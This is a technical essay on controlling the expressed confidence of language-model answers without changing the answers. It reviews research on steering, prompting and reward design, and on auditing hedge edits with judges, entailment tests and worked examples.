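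In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a question and a finished answer, then asked it to choose a confidence category for that answer. Steering the activations at the line break just after the answer moved the rating up or down, but steering at the token just before the answer had no effect. In another test, they took the activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer and inserted them after a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer were unchanged.

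Changing the activations after the model has written "Los Angeles" can't alter those words, because this kind of model computes each token only from the tokens before it. The change can still affect what follows, and a model left to write freely might add, "Actually, it could be San Diego." Limiting the steered part to a rating prevents this, and a program can then turn the rating into a hedge.

### Accuracy losses in other uses of steering

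Tests on other behaviours suggest that steering can do much more damage than Ji and colleagues found. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues tested Auto Steer, a commercial tool that selects features from a plain-language description of the desired behaviour. They used it to steer two Llama models with 14 descriptions, such as "funny" and "concise", while the models answered 171 MMLU questions.

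| Model | No change | Prompt asking for the behaviour | Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% |

Steering produced more of the desired behaviour than prompting did, but it greatly reduced accuracy, while prompting did not. Steering also made the replies less coherent, and any reply without a properly marked answer counted as wrong. The drop in accuracy varied by behaviour. The 8B model's accuracy was 60.8% when the researchers steered it towards concise replies and 24.7% when they steered it towards educational ones.

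None of the 14 descriptions was for a hedged style, although one was for an "authoritative and confident" style. The study also tested the tool only at its default strength, and a weaker setting might have done less harm. Prompting can also reduce accuracy. The MetaFaith prompt for hedging lowered the accuracy of small models by three or four points.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) varied the steering strength for 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, again without testing hedging. As the strength increased, the desired behaviour usually became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. If hedging follows the same pattern, raising the strength too far would make the answers worse without making them sound any less sure.

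Ji and colleagues probably avoided such large losses because they steered only when the wording sounded surer than the samples justified, and set the maximum strength separately for each model. Their questions also had short factual answers, so steering had no long chain of reasoning to disrupt. Anyone steering longer replies would have to measure the loss again, and should also compare steering with a plain prompt.

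## Why the answer moves when the hedging is controlled

Prompting, fine-tuning and steering all changed some answers when researchers wanted to change only the tone. This has several causes, and each needs a different remedy.

### A hedge placed before the answer

A model predicts each token from the ones before it, so a reply that begins "I'm not sure, but" can give a different answer from one that begins "It is".

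Suppose a model has learned from 100 replies to the question about California's largest city, and people who named the wrong city hedged more often (the numbers are invented):

| | Begins "It is" | Begins "I'm not sure, but" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| San Diego | 15 | 15 | 30 |

A model that reproduces these replies gives Los Angeles a probability of 60/75, or 80%, after "It is" and 10/25, or 40%, after "I'm not sure, but". When the model chooses its own opening, it names Los Angeles 70% of the time. If a developer forces the hedge onto every reply, that share drops to 40% and San Diego becomes the more likely answer.

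The best recent test of this is *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026). It studied three open reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, with 32 billion parameters each. When a model had just stated its final answer and was about to stop, the researchers replaced that statement with a hedged sentence containing the same answer, such as "Perhaps the answer is X", and let the model continue. The table shows the probability that the next word began a second thought (such as "Wait" or "But") and how often the model finished reasoning within 256 tokens. The figures after the hedge combine the published baselines and changes.

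| Model | Second thought, original | Second thought, hedged | Finished soon, original | Finished soon, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 4.9% | 35.2% | 97.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5.4% | 37.0% | 97.7% | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 13.9% | 46.4% | 91.7% | 75.0% |

A neutral replacement, "So the answer is X", raised the probability of a second thought in Qwen 3 only to 14.9%, so most of the effect came from the hedge.

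Confident sentences had the opposite effect, but the evidence is weaker. The researchers inserted them earlier in the reasoning, where the model was about to reconsider. Replacing Qwen 3's statement with a confident one raised the share of runs that finished within 128 tokens from 6.8% to 13.4%, while replacing it with the neutral sentence raised the share to 9.7%. Adding a confident sentence after the original statement raised the share to 34.1%. Adding the neutral sentence instead raised it to 25.0%, so much of the increase came from repeating the answer.

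A model that reconsiders may still end up with the same answer. In about 87% of runs, the models proposed only one distinct answer, although they proposed an answer about eight times on average. Cheng and colleagues don't report how often the inserted sentences changed the final answer, but they do report this for a related test in which they lowered the models' confidence by steering. When the models started from a correct answer to a question they sometimes got wrong, the share of runs that ended with a wrong answer rose from 7% to 9% for Olmo 3, from 12% to 13% for Qwen 3 and from 9% to 13% for the DeepSeek model. When they started from a wrong answer, the share that ended with the right one rose by about two points for each model. Chance could explain any one of these small differences, but all six were in the direction of more switching, and the gains and losses would partly cancel out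 in net accuracy.

Much older models were also sensitive to such phrases. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) put 50 different phrases after trivia questions and had GPT-3 complete the answer. Surprisingly, its accuracy averaged 47% after phrases that expressed doubt and only 40% after phrases that expressed certainty. On TriviaQA, it was 63% with no added phrase, 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's", and 42% after "I'm certain it's". Verbs that presuppose a fact lowered accuracy the most. On questions about capital cities, accuracy was 14% after "We realize it's" and 100% after many other phrases. The 2023 version of GPT-4 was less sensitive, with 82.2% accuracy after hedges and 79.3% after emphatic phrases.

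The hedge made the right answer less likely in the California example, but in GPT-3 expressions of certainty had that effect. The effect of a phrase seems to depend on what a model has learned to predict after it, so a team can't assume that asking for a confident tone will improve the answers.

An instruction about wording can change a model's answers. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) identified phrases that tended to appear in a model's reasoning when it gave its chosen answer a high probability. They then told seven models either to avoid such phrases or to use them. Accuracy for a Qwen3 model rose from 75.9% to 82.6% when it had to avoid the phrases and to 81.5% when it had to use them. For the reasoning version of Phi-4, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 73.4% when it had to avoid them and to 71.4% when it had to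 use them. Since opposite instructions had similar effects, the extra instruction itself may have mattered more than the phrases.

The remedy is to have the model write the answer before the hedge, which also gives it more information for choosing the hedge. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that a model stating its confidence first can only estimate its chance of solving the problem, while afterwards it can judge the answer it gave. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that confidence stated after answering was better calibrated in nearly every setting, though usually by a modest amount. Kumaran and colleagues found only a weak signal of confidence in Gemma 3 27B just before the answer.

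A program can show the reader the words in a different order than the model wrote them. It can wait until the model has written "Los Angeles" and chosen a confidence level, then display "I'm not sure, but my guess is Los Angeles."

### Tones that go with certain answers

The hedge changed the probabilities in the California example only because hedges and wrong answers occurred together in the training replies. Real training data contains similar links. Mielke and colleagues used short word sequences in the questions to predict how BlenderBot would reply. Questions beginning with "Who" or "Which" tended to get less confident replies and more wrong ones. The examples with the confident control token would therefore have had a different mix of questions and answers from those with the doubtful tokens.

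This would do no harm if the model learned that the question alone determines the answer. But in the first round of training, each question came with only one reply, in one tone, so the model had no direct way to learn which differences the token should control. It could learn to follow the confident token with a plain statement, or with the kind of well-known name that often answers an easy question.

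Zhou and colleagues counted phrases in a popular training dataset's posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" were more common in answers, at 436 times per million words compared with 222 in questions. People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", so a model may associate certainty with someone who doesn't know the answer. The researchers suggest this could be why GPT-3 was less accurate after confident phrases, but they didn't test it by changing the training data.

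Fine-tuning on a current model's own replies could reinforce a link between doubt and error. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged wrong answers more often than right ones, but their wording distinguished the two only slightly better than guessing, with a score of 0.56 where guessing scores 0.5. Because the link is so weak, a model that learned it would probably change only a minority of its answers when told to hedge.

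Mielke and colleagues discarded wrong replies before the first round of training, so expressions of doubt were no longer associated with errors, but tone was still linked to the type of question. A more thorough remedy would be to include every answer in every tone. If each of the 100 California replies appeared once with "It is" and once with "I'm not sure, but", Los Angeles would account for 70% of the answers after either opening. The model would also learn to state wrong answers as confidently as right ones, so the tone would have to be set using a separate confidence estimate. This remedy doesn't suit Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which has to train the model to use different hedges for different answers.

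### Rewards that work against each other

Reinforcement learning can also change a model's answers when it rewards both correct answers and confidence that matches the model's accuracy. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed the conflict between these two objectives using gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to a model's parameters most quickly improves an objective. If the gradients for two objectives point in roughly opposite directions, a step that improves one makes the other worse.

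Let *R*(*y*) be 1 if reply *y* is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let φ(*y*) be the confidence attached to that reply. Let *c* be the model's average confidence and ℓ the penalty for poor calibration. The alignment between the gradient for accuracy and the gradient for calibration is then

−(∂ℓ/∂*c*) × Cov(*R*, φ).

In an overconfident model, extra confidence increases the penalty, so ∂ℓ/∂*c* is positive. The covariance is also positive if right replies tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. The whole expression is then negative, so the two objectives conflict.

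Suppose a model gives a right answer with confidence 0.9 in half of its samples and a wrong answer with confidence 0.7 in the other half. Its average confidence is 0.8, but its accuracy is only 50%. The model can lower the average by giving the right answer less often. If the right answer's share falls to 40%, average confidence falls to 0.78 and accuracy to 40%. Keeping the answers and lowering both confidence scores would be better, but a single reward for the whole reply applies to the answer and the confidence together, so training can change either one.

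In this example, the change made calibration worse, widening the gap between confidence and accuracy from 30 to 38 percentage points. It counts as an improvement in the proof because the proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed. This assumption is reasonable for training that compares confidence with a target calculated from replies the model has already written. But the proof doesn't show that better calibration must reduce accuracy.

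Ma and colleagues' remedy is to have the model write its reasoning and answer first, then a confidence score. The reward for correctness changes only the probabilities of the reasoning and answer tokens, and the reward for calibration changes only those of the confidence score tokens. The target for the score combines whether the reply was right with the share of eight replies to the same question that were right. With equal weights and six of the eight right, the target would be 0.875 for a right reply and 0.375 for a wrong one.

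They trained Qwen3-8B in several ways and averaged the results over five mathematics tests:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, no stated confidence | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| One combined reward (an earlier method, RLCR) | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| The same method without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

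The last two rows are the cleanest comparison. Removing the separation lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled the calibration error. The evidence against RLCR is less clear. It was 3.9 points less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, but that model lost 3.0 points when it had to state its confidence, so the combined reward may account for only a small part of the difference.

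Finlay and colleagues did not use the separation. They added their rewards for correctness and calibration together, and their 7-billion-parameter model stayed within 2.1 points of the best accuracy among the methods they compared. They kept the correctness reward because a model trained only for calibration could earn a high reward by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

Rewarding the answer and the hedge separately doesn't hold the answers fixed either. Both come from the same parameters, so training one can still affect the other. A team that wants to keep its current answers could separate the two further by leaving the answering model unchanged and training only a second model that writes the hedge.

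### How freely the model can write

When every word of a reply can change, a model can produce the requested tone in many ways, and some of them change the answer. If someone asks for a confident reply, replacing an obscure name with a famous one can make it sound as confident as removing "I think" would.

Researchers measured this problem in other kinds of style transfer before anyone tried to control hedging. In *Style Transfer in Text*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2017) rewrote paper titles as news headlines and positive product reviews as negative ones, and did both in reverse. They measured transfer strength, the share of outputs that a classifier assigned to the new style, and content preservation, a similarity score based on the words in the original and the output. The two measures were negatively correlated in all three types of system, on both tasks.

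These are some of the results for titles:

| System | Outputs in the new style | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to reproduce its input | 1.4% | 0.98 |
| One writer with a style code, mildest version | 26.7% | 0.94 |
| One writer with a style code, strongest version | 59.6% | 0.90 |
| A separate writer for each style, mildest version | 84.2% | 0.87 |
| A separate writer for each style, strongest version | 99.2% | 0.83 |

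Pairs of unrelated titles had an average similarity of 0.61, so a drop from 0.98 to 0.83 is large. One of the systems with separate writers turned the headline "luxury fashion takes on fitness technology" into "foreign banking carbon on fitness technology", which is no longer about fashion.

On a graph of answer retention (vertical) against control success (horizontal), a program that copies every reply would be at the top left. The frontier is the highest retention that any available system achieves at each level of control, and it gradually falls as control increases. A badly designed system lies below the frontier and can improve on both measures at once. For example, a smaller version of the copying system scored only 3.5% for style and 0.91 for similarity, while one version with a style code scored 46.5% and 0.92. A lost answer may therefore result from a poor system rather than be an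 unavoidable effect of changing the tone.

The similarity measure probably exaggerates the slope for titles, because any new word can lower the score, even if it changes only the style. Fu and colleagues reduced this problem for reviews by ignoring words that express sentiment, but their score had a rank correlation of only 0.57 with human judgments. Word similarity is also a poor test of whether an answer has changed. Two city names can be very similar by this measure, so the score might barely drop if the answer switched from Los Angeles to San Diego.

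A model that is free to reword a text can also change how confident the text sounds, even when it is supposed to preserve the meaning. When Belem and colleagues had models repeatedly paraphrase medical text, small changes together turned a possibility into a finding. "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became a statement that the effusions "may be present", and then that they "are present".

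The remedy is to restrict what the model can write. The second round of training, which included showing BlenderBot its original reply, raised retention from 56.81% to 88.46%. A stricter system would keep the answer fixed and let the model add or remove only hedges.

### Whether the trade-off is necessary

Most answers can be worded to sound more or less confident without changing their content. "It is definitely Los Angeles" and "My best guess is Los Angeles" name the same city, and nearly any name or date can be phrased both ways. The exceptions are mostly requests where tone and content overlap, such as making "I don't know" sound more confident.

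A program can add a fixed phrase to the end of each reply, as Eikema and colleagues did for some of their training examples. This leaves every answer unchanged, but the result reads awkwardly. One phrase also can't express different levels of doubt about two claims in the same reply, and it can't make a hedged answer sound surer because the original hedge is still there.

Most of these studies used short factual questions, for which a team could avoid most of this trade-off. The model would write only the name or date, and a program would insert it into a sentence that a person had written for the chosen level of confidence. The answers would stay the same, the wording could be natural, and writing more of these sentences would allow finer control.

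Longer replies are harder because no one can write a suitable sentence in advance for every combination of claims. A model has to do some of the rewriting, and giving it the original answer makes it more likely to keep the claims but doesn't guarantee that it will. If the model preserves each claim 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will preserve every claim in a 20-claim reply only about 82% of the time. A program could copy everything except the hedges and leave those to the model. Some sentences would sound stiff, but the model would have far fewer chances to change a claim.

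## Checking that only the intended part changed

Even a tightly restricted editor will sometimes change an answer, so a team has to compare each edited reply with its original. It needs to save the question, both versions of the reply and the requested level of confidence. The team should first check whether the answer is the same, because the tone hardly matters if the reply now names a different city. It can then check whether the reply sounds as confident as requested and whether anything else changed.

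Overall figures such as net accuracy and total variation distance can't replace this comparison, because they don't identify the replies that changed.

### Did the answer survive?

The first step is to set aside replies that no longer answer the question. The grading prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* has a separate category for these, "not attempted", which includes "I have no idea" but not a random guess. Without such a category, an edit that turns "Los Angeles" into "I don't know" looks like a wrong answer, although the two problems have different causes and need different fixes.

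The easiest test for the remaining replies is a string match. Traditional exact-match scoring requires the whole reply to equal the accepted answer, so a hedged sentence always fails. Eikema and colleagues used a looser search, which looks for an accepted answer anywhere in the reply. That search would pass "It isn't Los Angeles" and would fail "L.A." if the abbreviation weren't on the list of accepted answers. It also can't show whether one wrong city has replaced another.

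A team can fix the last problem by searching the edited reply for the name the original reply gave, whether or not that name was right. If the name has disappeared, someone should look at the edit. If it is still there, another test has to check what the edited reply says about it.

That other test is usually a judge, a language model that reads the texts and gives a verdict. Hedges can bias the verdict. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took answers that people had already marked right or wrong and added phrases of doubt or certainty without changing the answers. Five models then judged each version against a reference answer. The table covers 844 correct answers written by GPT-4.

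| Judge | Accepted with no added phrase | Accepted with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

The hedges hardly affected people, whose accuracy on a sample of 100 answers was 87.3% without hedges and 87.0% with them. Llama 3 8B rejected 46.8% of wrong answers without hedges and 87.2% with them, because it had become more likely to reject anything that sounded unsure.

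A judge like this would distort a measurement of answer retention. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the plain answers, but reversed its verdict on 19.4% of the full set when a hedge was added. A team using it would measure retention at about 79%, even though no answer had changed. For phrases that expressed certainty, the figure would be about 98%. The team would wrongly conclude that adding doubt changes answers much more often than adding confidence does.

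All five judges are old, and a newer one may do better. Some of the added phrases, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", also sound like the start of a refusal. Changing the judges' instructions reduced the bias but didn't remove it. A team can measure the bias in its own judge by adding hedges to 100 answers with a template and counting how many verdicts switch, since none should.

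It also helps to ask the judge whether two replies give the same answer, rather than whether the edited one is correct. In the 2024 benchmark, people accepted "the early 20th century" as when jelly beans became associated with Easter, although the reference answer was the 1930s. That is reasonable when judging correctness, but an edit that replaced "the 1930s" with "the early 20th century" would have made the answer less precise.

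Judges make mistakes on this question too. Eikema and colleagues had GPT-5 decide whether pairs of replies contradicted each other, and it agreed with their own labels on 92 of 100 pairs. Suppose a judge is 92% accurate on both changed and unchanged answers, and it checks 200 edits, 10 of which changed the answer. It will flag about 9 of the 10 changed answers and about 15 of the 190 unchanged ones. Most of the flagged edits will have kept the answer, so a person should read all 24 or so, which takes a few minutes, before anyone reports a retention rate.

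### Why a good hedge can fail an entailment test

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The content score in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* gives full credit for entailment and half credit for a neutral verdict:

score = *p*(entailment) + 0.5 × *p*(neutral).

But "It may be Los Angeles" does not entail "It is Los Angeles", since something that may be true may also be false. The table uses invented probabilities to show what happens when a program tests whether an edited reply entails the original, "It is Los Angeles."

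| Edited reply | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city is Los Angeles. | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.975 |
| It may be Los Angeles. | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| California has many large cities. | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| It may be San Diego. | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

The second reply is what someone asking for doubt would want, yet it scores almost the same as a sentence that doesn't answer the question. Reversing the order of the texts helps here, because "It is Los Angeles" supports "It may be Los Angeles", but then edits that remove doubt get the low scores.

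An average score is also hard to interpret. The average is 0.9 if 80% of edits score 1 and the rest are neutral, but also if 90% score 1 and the rest contradict the original. One answer in ten has changed in the second case, and possibly none in the first.

Strong hedges cause another error. Eikema and colleagues found that models could read "almost impossible" as a contradiction even when two replies named the same person. In their judging prompt, they therefore instruct the model to remove hedges before comparing the texts. A team using entailment should also remove hedges from both versions, but keep words such as "roughly" or "some" that belong to the answer. It should test entailment in both directions, because "in 1994" entails "in the 1990s" but not the reverse.

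Once the hedges are removed, "It is almost impossible that it is Los Angeles" will pass as the same answer, so the next check has to reject it.

For short factual answers, it is probably best to search for the original name and then use a same-answer judge. Entailment is more useful for longer replies, where a program can split the text into claims and test each one to find additions and omissions.

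### Did the confidence reach its target?

Refusals can also distort tone scores. Under the scoring prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, an abstention should score near 0, but a firm statement that there isn't enough information should score near 100. An editor asked for more confidence could therefore write "There is not enough information to answer this" and get a high score. Refusals should count as failures of control, whatever their tone.

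A judge can then score the edited reply alone or compare it with the original. Only scoring the reply alone can show whether it reached a target such as 0.6, but this method can miss small changes. Belem and colleagues found that scoring models built on BERT gave uniformly high scores, which left little room to separate moderately sure texts from very sure ones. A direct comparison is more sensitive but gives only the direction of the change and a rough idea of its size, so it makes sense to use both methods.

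Judges are also less accurate at some levels of confidence than others. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash phrases from clinical notes and definitions of five levels, such as "probable" and "possible". When given one phrase at a time, it chose the right level for 78.4% of them. It did best on plain denials like "no evidence of" and worst on "possible".

Showing the model several phrases together helped with the difficult levels. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels, rose from 72.2 to 82.7 for "probable" and from 67.0 to 76.2 for "possible", but fell slightly for the two vaguest levels. This suggests giving a judge examples of the neighbouring levels along with the reply it scores. Fine rankings remain unreliable, since the model put five phrases in exactly the right order only 48% of the time.

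Human raters have similar difficulties, so one rater per reply is too few. Mielke and colleagues report that three people labelled the confidence of each BlenderBot reply. All three agreed less than half the time, but at least two agreed on 97.6% of replies. A majority vote will therefore usually produce a label, even if the vote is close. Because raters often disagree, the target should be a range, such as 0.55 to 0.70, rather than a single number.

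### Did anything else change?

An edit can keep the name and get the tone right but still change "some streams" to "all streams". A judge may notice this when nothing else has changed but miss it in a reworded paragraph. *Same Change, Different Meaning* measured that difference in November 2026 with a paired audit, in which each judge saw the same planted change in both settings.

For the audit, the researcher changed one qualifier in each of 80 short passages. Of these changes, 40 concerned modality (such as "may" becoming "will"), 29 concerned frequency or quantity, and 11 concerned precision. In the first setting, this was the only change. In the second, Gemma 4 31B also reworded the rest of the passage but kept the altered sentence word for word. Four models then judged whether each version preserved the meaning of the original. They should have rejected all 80 changes.

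In a third round, the judges saw the reworded passages again with a short checklist. It covered claims of fact, qualifications, negations and causes, as well as whether something was possible or necessary, how often it happened and how widely it applied. Under the checklist, an addition, an omission or a change of certainty was enough to reject a passage, even if the gist was the same.

The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the altered passage. The totals differ because 36 of the 960 planned calls produced no usable verdict.

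| Judge | Only the qualifier changed | Rest reworded too | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Among passages with a verdict in both settings, rewording raised the false approval rate by 23.3 percentage points for GLM and 60.0 for DeepSeek, with the other two models in between. The checklist then lowered it by 24.0 to 76.0 points. No passage changed in the opposite direction in either comparison, and the missing verdicts could not have reversed any of the results.

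The judges sometimes saw the change and approved it anyway. One passage said that people "often" mistake familiarity for understanding, and the altered version said "always". DeepSeek rejected this when it was the only change. After the rewording, it mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" and approved the passage. With the checklist, it rejected the same text because of that shift. At least in this case, the judge noticed the difference but seems to have lacked a clear standard for judging it.

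The evidence for the checklist is weaker than the table suggests, because the audit hardly tested whether the checklist leads judges to reject good rewrites. The only acceptable version the judges saw was the original passage with a heading added. GLM approved 74 of 78 of these without the checklist and 69 of 77 with it, so the checklist may make it too strict. A review of 24 reworded passages also found a possible change of meaning besides the planted one in 20 of them. The judges may therefore have rejected some passages for those other changes.

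The audit used one rewriting model, and one person selected the test cases. Five of the eight comparisons failed at least one of the standards set in advance, mostly because too many verdicts were missing. Each prompt also included a flat denial of the original passage, which may have made a changed qualifier look harmless by comparison. The exact percentages could easily differ elsewhere, but rewording had a large effect on all four judges.

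A team can't use this checklist unchanged to check confidence edits, because it requires the judge to reject any change in certainty, so every successful edit would fail. The team could remove the confidence wording from both versions before the judge sees them, or tell the judge which phrases the editor was allowed to change.

The audit also gives a reason to keep edits small. If the editor may only add, remove or replace marked hedges, a program can list every word that differs and reject the edit if anything else has changed, without using a judge. Rewrites of whole paragraphs have to be checked by a judge, and these are the edits in which judges miss the most.

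### How later rewrites undo the edit

After a reply passes every check, another model may shorten it, put it into plain language or fix its style, which can change the confidence again. *Same Change, Different Meaning* cites earlier work by Nnamdi and colleagues (2026) as showing that summaries and rewrites can shift certainty in clinical, legal and scientific text, a problem they call "epistemic erosion". Its subtitle describes the problem as an error class beyond hallucination, since a rewrite can lose a "may" without inventing any facts.

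Belem and colleagues' study of certainty distortion (June 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. They gave five models 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. The models paraphrased each sentence, and also rewrote the scientific ones as newspaper reports and the radiology ones for patients.

Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain. The researchers gave it both versions without labelling the original, and it chose from five options ranging from "clearly A" to "clearly B". Judges can favour whichever text comes first, so the researchers ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. If the two verdicts agreed on the direction of the difference but not its size, the researchers kept the smaller difference. If the verdicts disagreed on the direction, they counted the pair as a tie when working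 out how often certainty had gone up or down.

The distortion rate is the share of sentences whose certainty changed. The last two columns give the number of increases for each decrease.

| Model | Average distortion | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 30.0% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.5% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
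| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.7% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.4% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered certainty about equally often in the scientific sentences but raised it far more often in the medical ones, while Llama lowered certainty more often in the medical ones. Newspaper-style rewriting caused the most distortion, up to 75.3%.

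Sentences that already sound unsure are the most likely to be made more certain. Four of the five models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the scientific sentences that had sounded least sure. An answer that an editor has just hedged would belong to that group.

Repeated rewriting can make this worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. Most models rarely made sentences sound less certain, so the errors did not cancel out. In the scientific sentences, nearly all the change came in the first round. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per word, so the models had more to remove, but the researchers don't claim this explains the difference.

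These rates depend on a judgment that people often disagree about. In a test with 240 pairs of sentences and 129 participants, Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human verdict better than a typical participant did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.34. That makes it a reasonable way to compare models over hundreds of sentences, but its verdict on a single edit is weak evidence. The distortion rate also counts slight changes, some of which many readers would not notice.

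Du and colleagues found that models leaned more strongly towards certainty in longer clinical texts. Three models summarised 1,200 documents for clinicians and rewrote them for patients. When a condition such as pneumonia still appeared in the output, the models kept its original level of uncertainty only 34% to 46% of the time. They stated an uncertain condition as definite in 38% to 45% of cases, and hedged more than the original in fewer than 3%.

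Rules extracted the conditions and their hedges, and two reviewers with medical backgrounds judged 82% of a sample of these extractions correct, so the rates are approximate. BERTScore, a common automatic measure that compares texts by how similar their words are in meaning, would have missed the problem because it stayed around 82% in every experimental condition.

Telling the model to keep the uncertainty helps only partly. In the clinical study, an instruction to preserve hedges and add nothing new raised the share of hedges that survived by 7 to 19 points, to about 63% at best. Belem and colleagues added instructions one at a time to preserve the meaning, not invent content, and preserve the certainty. Together, these lowered distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for newspaper-style rewrites. The instruction about certainty made increases and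 decreases in certainty roughly equal, but about four in ten sentences still changed.

Other obvious remedies did worse. Always choosing the most probable next word increased distortion in every model. Using a larger model did not reliably reduce it. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the newspaper-style rewrites, compared with 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the full GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the nano version.

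The confidence edit should therefore be the last step that changes the text. If another step has to follow it, the team should repeat the checks on the version that users will read. A program can confirm that each hedge is still there word for word, but someone should also read the sentences around it. In one passage from the paired audit, the edited sentence was still intact, but the next one stated an exception to it.

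### A worked audit of 200 answers

Suppose a team asks an editor to make 200 answers sound less sure. Before the edit, 120 were correct and 80 were wrong. The team compares every pair and gets these invented results:

| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control success | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| Retention of correct answers | 114 of 120 | 95% |
| Retention of wrong answers | 62 of 80 | 77.5% |
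| New refusals | 8 of 200 | 4% |
| Changed qualifiers, where the answer survived | 11 of 176 | 6% |

Net accuracy fell only from 60% to 59%, even though 24 answers changed, because four of the wrong answers became correct. Only 155 of the 200 edits reached the right tone, kept the answer and left every qualifier alone. The team has to count these edits directly rather than calculate the number from the table, because some edits failed more than one check.

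The most informative result is that the editor preserved correct answers more often than wrong ones. The 95% intervals are about 90% to 98% for correct answers and 67% to 85% for wrong ones, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The editor may be answering the question from its own knowledge, or its training may have covered only correct originals, as BlenderBot's did. Of the 18 wrong answers that were lost, 5 became refusals, 9 became different wrong answers and only 4 became correct, so the editor probably wasn't simply correcting mistakes. The team should lock the original names and dates so that the editor can't replace them.

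Refusals usually mean that the method lowered the model's expressed confidence too far. If they occur mainly at the lowest confidence targets, the team can remove phrases such as "I have no idea" from the editor's list or, if it is steering the model, reduce the steering strength.

Refusals account for 8 of the 20 failures of control. The other 12 need a closer look. Replies that came back unchanged suggest that the editor copies too readily, while replies that sound much less sure than requested suggest that the phrases are poorly matched to the numbers. Very high control success with low retention would suggest that the editor has too much freedom to write a new reply.

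The team should list the qualifiers that changed. If most of them are "may" and "roughly", the editor is probably treating parts of the answer as hedges, and should be given the question and a list of locked words. If the changes are more varied, the editor is probably rewriting more of the text than it should.

The count of 11 also depends on how well the judge finds changed qualifiers. The team can estimate this by planting 20 of them among the edits. If the judge finds 15 of the 20 and raises no false alarms, it catches about three quarters, so the true number in the original edits is probably closer to 15 than 11. Including 20 harmless rewrites in the test would also show how often the judge rejects good edits.
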